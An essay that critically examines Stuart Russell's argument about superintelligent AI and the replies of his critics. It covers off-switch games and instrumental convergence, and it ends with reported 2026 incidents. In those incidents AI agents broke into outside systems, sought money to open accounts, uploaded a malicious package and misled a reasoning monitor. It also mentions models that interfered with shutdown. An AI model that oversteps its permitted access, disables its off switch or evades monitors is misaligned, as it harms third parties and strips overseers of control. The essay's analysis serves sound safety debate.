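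The last claim goes too far. AI could prevent fatal car accidents for years before any disaster, and it would still have saved those lives. Russell also leaves out the harm that delay can do. If safety work holds up a useful medical system by a year, patients may die who would otherwise have lived. This omission was a minor problem in 2019, because he was asking researchers to build AI differently, not to stop. It is more serious for people who now want to slow development down. They can still argue that a year's delay does little harm compared with a permanent loss, but they have to weigh the two.

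Zuckerberg, who had told people not to worry about superintelligent AI, has since set out to build it. His company, now called Meta, created Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025. In a public letter that July, he wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" and would "raise novel safety concerns", which is close to what he had criticized others for saying.

Russell cites nuclear power as evidence that neglected risks destroy benefits. He says the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 severely curtailed the industry. Italy gave up nuclear power in 1990, and Belgium, Germany, Spain and Switzerland announced plans to do so. The net capacity added each year from 1991 to 2010 was about a tenth of what it had been just before Chernobyl.

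Chernobyl cannot explain all of the drop. Reactors often take around a decade to plan and build, so utilities would have had to order many of the early 1990s reactors before the accident. American utilities had been canceling orders since the mid-1970s, before Three Mile Island, because construction costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected. Russell's comparison of the two periods includes these losses in the damage from the accidents.

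Public fear also caused some of the harm. The Japanese authorities count more than 2,000 deaths in Fukushima Prefecture from the strain of evacuation and its aftermath, but by 2018 they had attributed one death to radiation. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that Germany's nuclear phase-out led to about 1,100 additional deaths a year, mostly because coal plants replaced the reactors and polluted the air. A critic of Russell could use his own example to argue that exaggerated fear of a technology can also lead to deaths.

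A weaker version of Russell's point holds. The accidents set off much of the fear, which better reactors and better-trained operators would have prevented. The case gives engineers a reason to look for faults early and fix them, and also to describe them accurately, since an alarmed public may not distinguish a bad design from a good one. It offers only limited guidance on superintelligent AI, because the nuclear industry survived its accidents and could learn from them, while Russell fears a first failure that leaves nobody able to try again.

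### Pinker's culture of safety

Steven Pinker argued against sounding the alarm about AI, because the "culture of safety in advanced societies" would deal with its serious risks. Russell answers that this culture produced Chernobyl, Fukushima and runaway global warming. Chernobyl is a poor example, since Pinker could say that he didn't have the secretive Soviet nuclear industry in mind. International nuclear experts introduced the term "safety culture" in their 1986 report on Chernobyl to name what had been missing there. Fukushima is a much stronger example because it happened in a rich democracy.

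Russell's other, better answer is that a culture of safety consists of people who point out how things could fail and then prevent it, so Pinker cannot rely on that culture while telling its members to be quiet. Pinker had already responded to this line of thought in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (January 2019), where he replied to an earlier article by Russell. He accused Russell of a "two-step" of imagining outlandish technologies without obvious safeguards and then announcing that safeguards are necessary. He wrote that engineers never build complex technology to pursue one goal regardless of the consequences, and that even his food processor has a safety guard.

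Pinker and Russell agree that powerful machines need safeguards. Pinker assumes that ordinary engineering will provide them. It does for food processors, because the danger is obvious and a faulty design injures a few people before the maker changes it. Russell thinks the ordinary way of building AI is itself the problem, so more of the same engineering would not fix it.

Events in 2026 tested Pinker's assumption. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside organizations' systems. In UW News' *Q&A* (2026), the security researcher Franziska Roesner said she was not worried about "runaway AI", but she found the incidents alarming because companies were building complex, connected systems "without much in the way of standard safeguards and auditing". On her account, two of the richest companies in the field lacked the habits that Pinker expected of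 advanced societies. After a debate with the physicist Max Tegmark, Etzioni (2026) reported in *Etzioni on AI* that they disagreed about whether the OpenAI breakout was rogue AI or human error, but that both expected self-regulation by companies to fail and wanted to give an AI system no more access than its task requires.

Pinker now concedes more about the risks of AI than he did. The subtitle of his *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) calls the dangers of AI real but says that "doomerism may be counterproductive". In November he criticized *AI 2027*, a forecast that the blogger Scott Alexander had helped write. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), Pinker separates "AI safety" from "AI doom". Someone can consistently want AI safety and reject AI doom, but this position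 is much narrower than saying that a culture of safety makes warnings unnecessary, and it is compatible with most of what Russell asked AI researchers to do.

### Tribalism, and who profits from a warning

Russell objects when Etzioni attributes the warnings to fear, but he explains the dismissals in much the same way. He calls them "various forms of denial", which assumes that they are wrong. He also suspects that the AI100 panel wrote its sentence about superhuman robots out of tribalism, an instinct to defend AI against attack. He does offer arguments alongside these explanations.

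The evidence for tribalism is weak. A quarter of the fellows in Etzioni's survey answered that superintelligence would never come, and they answered anonymously, with no audience to impress or colleagues to defend. Etzioni himself doesn't fit the theory well. As the 2014 forum post *Etzioni: AI will empower us, not exterminate us* noted, he co-wrote one of the best-known early papers on long-term AI safety in 1994. He and Daniel Weld proposed that planning programs should follow rules against harmful side effects, an idea close to Russell's concern about what an objective leaves out.

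Survey evidence also suggests that AI researchers as a whole take the risk seriously. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. The survey shows that researchers can be loyal to their field and still fear what it might produce. But they may have become more worried after 2019, so it doesn't show what they thought when Russell wrote.

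The two sides still question each other's character. When Pinker declined Alexander's challenge to a public debate, Alexander (2026) called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable" in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*.

The most common accusation against people who warn about AI has changed from knowing too little about it, in 2014, to profiting from it, in 2026. Ng told the Senate forum in 2023 that large companies exaggerated the dangers to obtain rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. He repeated the charge in September 2026, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused AI developers of gambling with people's lives. Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, put the chance of an AI doomsday at 0% and said that the AI leaders who warn of one must have hidden motives (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*).

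The dispute reached Washington that autumn. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is used to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called this "regulatory capture", according to Axios in "AI leaders beg" (December 2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry turns rules meant to restrain it into rules that benefit it.

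Alexander replies that experts outside the companies are just as worried, and that the heads of the companies gave the same warnings before they had companies. Sam Altman, for example, called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI. David Karpf, a critic of the doom predictions, also believes the people making them are sincere. But Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, adds that their belief is no reason for anyone else to share it.

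Sincerity doesn't fully answer Sacks either. Testing and paperwork cost a small company a larger share of its income than a big one, so a rule can protect established firms even if its proposer is sincerely afraid. Legislators can reduce the problem by exempting small developers, or by tying duties to the number of users, as Ng recommended to the Senate forum. The wait that Amodei proposes would fall first on the companies with the strongest models, including his own, so it is poorly suited to shutting out newcomers, though a government power to block training could do so more easily.

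Critics of the warnings have interests of their own. Huang's company, Nvidia, would sell fewer chips if AI development slowed. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups have promoted the attacks on people who warn about AI, though he concedes that well-funded groups are also spreading the warnings. These interests are a good reason to check what each side says about its own products, but neither Huang's chip sales nor Amodei's business plan is evidence about whether people could control a superintelligent machine.

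## The claim that the machines would stay under control

Russell writes that perhaps the most common reply from AI researchers is that "we can always just switch it off." If they are right, a badly chosen objective would be a minor problem, because anyone could shut the machine down, and most of his case would fail. Other opponents expect the machine to have no drive to preserve itself, or to be too intelligent to pursue a harmful goal.

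### The off switch

Alan Turing raised the idea of switching machines off in a 1951 radio lecture. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes the passage, in which he supposed that machines might come to think better than people and that people might still keep them subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Russell says that Turing did not put much faith in this. The passage is weak evidence for that, because Turing's point was that people should feel "greatly humbled" even if it worked, and he didn't say whether it would.

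Russell's own answer is that a superintelligent machine would foresee an attempt to switch it off and prevent it. He often says that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead, meaning that a machine with a fixed objective will usually fail to achieve it if someone switches it off. The machine would therefore have a reason to resist even if it had no wish to live.

Suppose a machine's only objective is to finish a task, and it will succeed unless someone switches it off, which has a 10% chance of happening. Disabling the switch removes that risk but introduces a 2% chance of failure, perhaps because it takes time. The machine's chance of success would still rise from 90% to 98%, so it disables the switch. It would do this whether the task was fetching coffee or curing cancer.

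This calculation leaves out what people would do if they caught the machine tampering. If they would shut it down for good, and they have a chance c of catching it, tampering succeeds with probability (1 − c) × 98%. That is better than 90% only if c is below about 8%. A machine under close watch therefore has reason to leave its switch alone. But people could infer little from its good behavior about what it would do once it could tamper unnoticed.

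Russell says people could no more "just switch it off" when facing a superintelligent machine than they could beat AlphaGo by putting stones on the right squares. The comparison assumes that the machine already has the advantage. Go players start with an empty board, while the people who run a data center start with control of the building and the power supply. Russell's argument explains why the machine would have a motive to resist, but whether it could succeed depends on how capable it is and how well people guard the switch.

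### Survival as a means to an end

Pinker and LeCun deny that the machine would have a motive to escape human control. Pinker wrote that stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and LeCun said that machines would have no instinct for self-preservation unless people built one in. Russell replies that the machine would still aim to stay switched on and acquire resources, because doing so would help it reach its other goals. Such aims are called instrumental goals.

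LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made their case at greater length in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, September 2019). They argued that humans associate intelligence with dominance because both helped our primate ancestors to reproduce. AI systems never went through natural selection, so their intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it." They noted that orangutans are also intelligent but live mostly alone, and that the females do not seek dominance. This is a good reply to the claim that intelligence itself produces a desire for power, but it doesn't answer Russell's argument, which requires only that a machine have a goal and be good at finding ways to reach it.

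LeCun, Zador and Russell then argued about the essay on Facebook. Russell described a toy problem in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee, a person might switch it off, and the robot can press a button that switches off the person. The robot's best solution is to press the button. Zador objected that real people would retaliate, so attacking them would rarely be the best plan. Russell answered, correctly, that attacking was the best plan in the problem as he had defined it, but Zador was asking whether the real world resembles that problem.

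LeCun said he understood the argument, but that it would matter only if people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and foolish enough to give them terrible objectives without safeguards. He argued that a robot sent to fetch coffee has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. He also proposed that designers put safeguards into the objective and keep the ability to add more. If a machine still had to be stopped, he said, a second machine built only for that purpose could defeat it.

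The point about the coffee is correct, but some jobs, such as running a power grid, have no end. Adding safeguards later works only if the machine allows it, and a machine might resist a change to its objective for the same reason it might resist being shut down. Philosophers disagree about whether it would. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that a rational agent need not preserve its goals, while J. Dmitri Gallow finds at least some tendency to preserve them.

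During the exchange, LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks years earlier. Russell replied that this proved his point, since the company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun saw nothing remarkable in a company noticing a bad side effect and correcting it. Both were partly right. Intelligent people had deployed a bad objective, and they could replace it because the algorithm had no means of stopping them. In a conversation with Pinker that the Future of Life Institute published in June 2020, Russell recalled LeCun admitting that clicks had been "the incorrect objective", but in the Facebook thread it was Russell who had said that.

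Pinker offered two counterexamples in the 2020 conversation. His iPhone does nothing to stop him from dropping it into a toilet, and a bee dies when it stings to defend its colony. The iPhone is a poor example because it doesn't plan. The bee is a better one because it shows that a system can sacrifice itself for another goal. But this is compatible with Russell's argument, in which survival matters only as far as it makes a system more likely to achieve its goal.

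Pinker also repeated his 2019 objection that engineers don't build machines to pursue one goal regardless of the consequences, and called such a machine "self-evidently unintelligent". Russell called the number of goals a red herring. He argued that a machine's goals, however many it has, amount to one ranking of possible futures, and that the ranking will leave things out. Nobody's list of human values includes the color of the sky, he said, but many people would be upset if a machine changed it.

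Russell was right that a longer list doesn't guarantee safety, but he conceded that it reduces the risk. Pinker wanted engineers to "test the living daylights" out of a system before giving it control of anything. Russell answered that Intel had tested its Pentium chip on billions of multiplications and still missed a fault in the circuit. Earlier in the conversation, though, he had said he did not find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, because people would probably get early warnings and then solve the problem or restrict further development. Pinker expects something similar, but Russell thinks it will happen only if people keep discussing how the machines could fail.

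### Does any objective lead to self-preservation?

Russell writes that the machine will have these aims "as subgoals of any objective we do build in." Taken literally, this is false, because a machine whose objective is to switch itself off has no reason to stay on. Gallow gives a more ordinary example in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). If a machine must bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to hoard resources would only delay it.

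Gallow also asked what a perfectly rational agent would tend to do if its desires were chosen at random. He found a bias toward keeping its desires, leaving less to chance and having more choices later, but no general bias toward survival or acquiring resources. But developers don't choose a machine's goals at random, so his result doesn't show what a machine trained for useful work would do. Most useful tasks take time, and a machine can't finish them if someone switches it off.

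Other researchers have tried to prove that, for most goals, a machine does best to stay on. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a theorem about agents that maximize rewards. The basic idea is to count possibilities. Suppose a machine can end up switched off or in one of three other states, and each of the four is equally likely to carry the highest reward. The machine then does best to stay on in three cases out of four.

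Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, responds by replacing the single "off" state with many harmless states that the machine can never leave, in which it does things like count sheep. If there are twelve of these states, the highest reward lies in one of them in 12 cases out of 15, and by the same reasoning most machines would end up there. The machine is as harmless in these states as when it was off, so the count depends heavily on how the modeler divides up the possibilities.

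Thorstad's other objection is that a machine might find power useful without seeking enough of it to disempower humanity. Similarly, money would help him reach many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. This exposes a gap in Russell's argument, though Russell could reply that the machine would need something like Thorstad's scruples, and that nobody knows how to specify them completely.

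Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a middle position. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but says it often won't predict what an agent will do, because we can't always tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. The prediction is more reliable for an agent with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power. The argument is therefore stronger for the superintelligent machines that worry Russell than for today's machines.

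### Intelligence and good goals

Russell rejects the idea that a sufficiently intelligent machine would find the right goals by itself. He says that the philosopher David Hume refuted this idea in the 18th century. Hume held that reason can tell us what is true and how to get what we want, but cannot by itself make us want anything. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis applies this to machines: more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Russell gives the example of a self-driving car, which doesn't start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 as it becomes a better driver.

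"Refuted" is too strong, since philosophers from Immanuel Kant onward have argued that reason can set ends as well as find means. Engineers have less reason to doubt the orthogonality thesis, because they can give a reinforcement learning program any reward. Pinker also accepts the thesis, calling its name a "fancy-schmancy" term for Hume's distinction, and LeCun and Zador write that intelligence does not provide the goal. All three find it reassuring that people will choose the machines' goals, but this is what alarms Russell.

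The thesis concerns what is possible in principle, so it refutes the claim that intelligence guarantees good goals but doesn't show that bad goals are likely. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at Portland State University, replied on this point in a New York Times opinion piece, *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (2019). She discussed Russell's example of a climate-control system that lowers carbon dioxide by eliminating the human population. She argued that such a machine would have superhuman general intelligence but no common sense, and that this combination may be impossible. In her view, a machine's goals would develop along with the rest of its intelligence as it took part in human society, and its values and social judgment would restrain it.

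Mitchell admitted that she couldn't prove this. Her argument is convincing about common sense, which a machine would need to carry out complicated plans among people, but less so about values. A successful swindler has excellent social judgment and uses it to find people he can cheat. Growing up in human society gives most people decent values, but they also start with a human brain, which a machine would not have.

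Rodney Brooks similarly argued that a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of goals set by people could not do so "without understanding the ways in which it was causing problems for those same humans." He may well be right, but a program could understand a harm without caring about it, just as a tobacco executive can know exactly how cigarettes kill people and still sell them.

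Russell makes this distinction but then overstates his case. He says that the behavior Brooks thinks impossible is "in fact, inevitable", because if the best plan for reaching the goals harms people, the goals must have omitted something that people value. That doesn't follow, because the designers may have included the harm but given it too little weight, and the machine would then take the harm into account and still accept it. The machine might also fail to find the best plan. And if its objective is to do what people would want, it could use its understanding of the harm to avoid it. At most, the behavior is inevitable for a machine that finds and carries out the best plan for a fixed objective that omits the harm.

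### A machine that is unsure what people want

Russell's remedy is to build machines that try to satisfy human preferences but are uncertain what those preferences are. He and his colleagues Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel used the off-switch game, a small mathematical model with one human and one robot, to show why this might help. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human, but it doesn't know U. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide.

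Acting is worth E[U], the average of U over the possibilities, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers, the human allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off when it is negative, so deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)]. This can never be less than either of the others. Suppose the action has an 80% chance of being worth +10 and a 20% chance of being worth −20:

| Robot's choice | If U is +10 (80%) | If U is −20 (20%) | Average |
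|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the human decide | +10 | 0 | 8 |

The robot gains 4 by leaving its switch working. If it were certain that U was +10, it would gain nothing by deferring to the human. If it also thought the human might make a mistake, it would do better to disable the switch.

The result assumes that the human judges correctly and that asking has no downside. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring is worth 8 − 12e, so the robot should act without asking once the human is wrong more than a third of the time. It should also act without asking if asking loses more than 4 in value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off. They also found that a robot that is less sure than it should be about what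 people want is less useful to them. If the robot can learn about U in some other way, it might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know and then decide for itself.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, exposes a more serious problem by letting the human and the machine know different things. The machine can always defer without loss if the human knows everything it knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. When each knows something the other doesn't, giving the human more information can even make the machine defer less. A superintelligent machine would probably know far more than the people supervising it, so the original game's reassuring result is least reliable for the machines that people would most need to control.

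The game also assumes that the machine is trying to help the human, which is the hardest part to build. Russell doesn't claim to have solved this. He told Pinker in 2020 that a machine might learn to change people's preferences instead of satisfying them, and that his approach faced "many, many really difficult research problems".

### What language models do

Russell wrote his article before chatbots based on language models became common, and these systems fit the standard model only partly. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a vast amount of human writing. This gives the training process a fixed objective, but it doesn't give the model a goal in the world, such as fetching coffee. They then train the model with rewards for answers that people prefer or for completed tasks, which is much closer to what Russell described. Tarsney notes that a language model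 is not very goal-directed on its own, but becomes more so when developers build it into a system that takes a user's objective, plans and acts.

In lectures since 2023, Russell has warned that a system that learns to imitate human writing may acquire goals similar to the writers', because people write in order to achieve things. Its makers may not know which goals it has acquired. In his 2019 article, the danger came instead from an objective that people had written down.

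Thorstad thinks that language models weaken the older worry. He gave Russell's cancer example to OpenAI's GPT-4o and asked it to imagine being the superintelligent computer. It refused to give everyone tumors and gave sensible moral reasons, so it did not interpret the instruction as literally as Russell's imaginary machine does. But the test shows only how the model answered a hypothetical question, not how it would act.

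In "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (September 2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which its models broke into outside organizations' systems. The company had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found that the models acted recklessly to complete their tasks and interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

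The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. It needed an email address to open an account there, tried to get a phone number to set up the email, and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. Nobody had built in a desire for money, so this is a small example of the instrumental reasoning Russell described. It also supports Thorstad's point about degree, because the model looked for money for a particular purchase and not for unlimited wealth. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt at concealment, which gives some support to LeCun and Pinker.

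The case is evidence against relying on a model's understanding to prevent harm. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model more often acknowledged that it might do real damage, but it generally kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model stopped its attack when it realized that its target was real, but in most reruns it continued.

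None of this tests whether a model would resist being switched off. In some other tests, models have interfered with a shutdown to finish a task, but critics attribute this to unclear instructions about whether the task or the shutdown should come first.

The incidents also bear on LeCun's proposal to use one machine to stop another. Anthropic found that its new live monitors would reliably have blocked this kind of behavior. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterward would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the surroundings were simulated. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Pinker had expected engineers to find such faults by testing, but Anthropic's tests before release had not shown that the problem was this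 severe.
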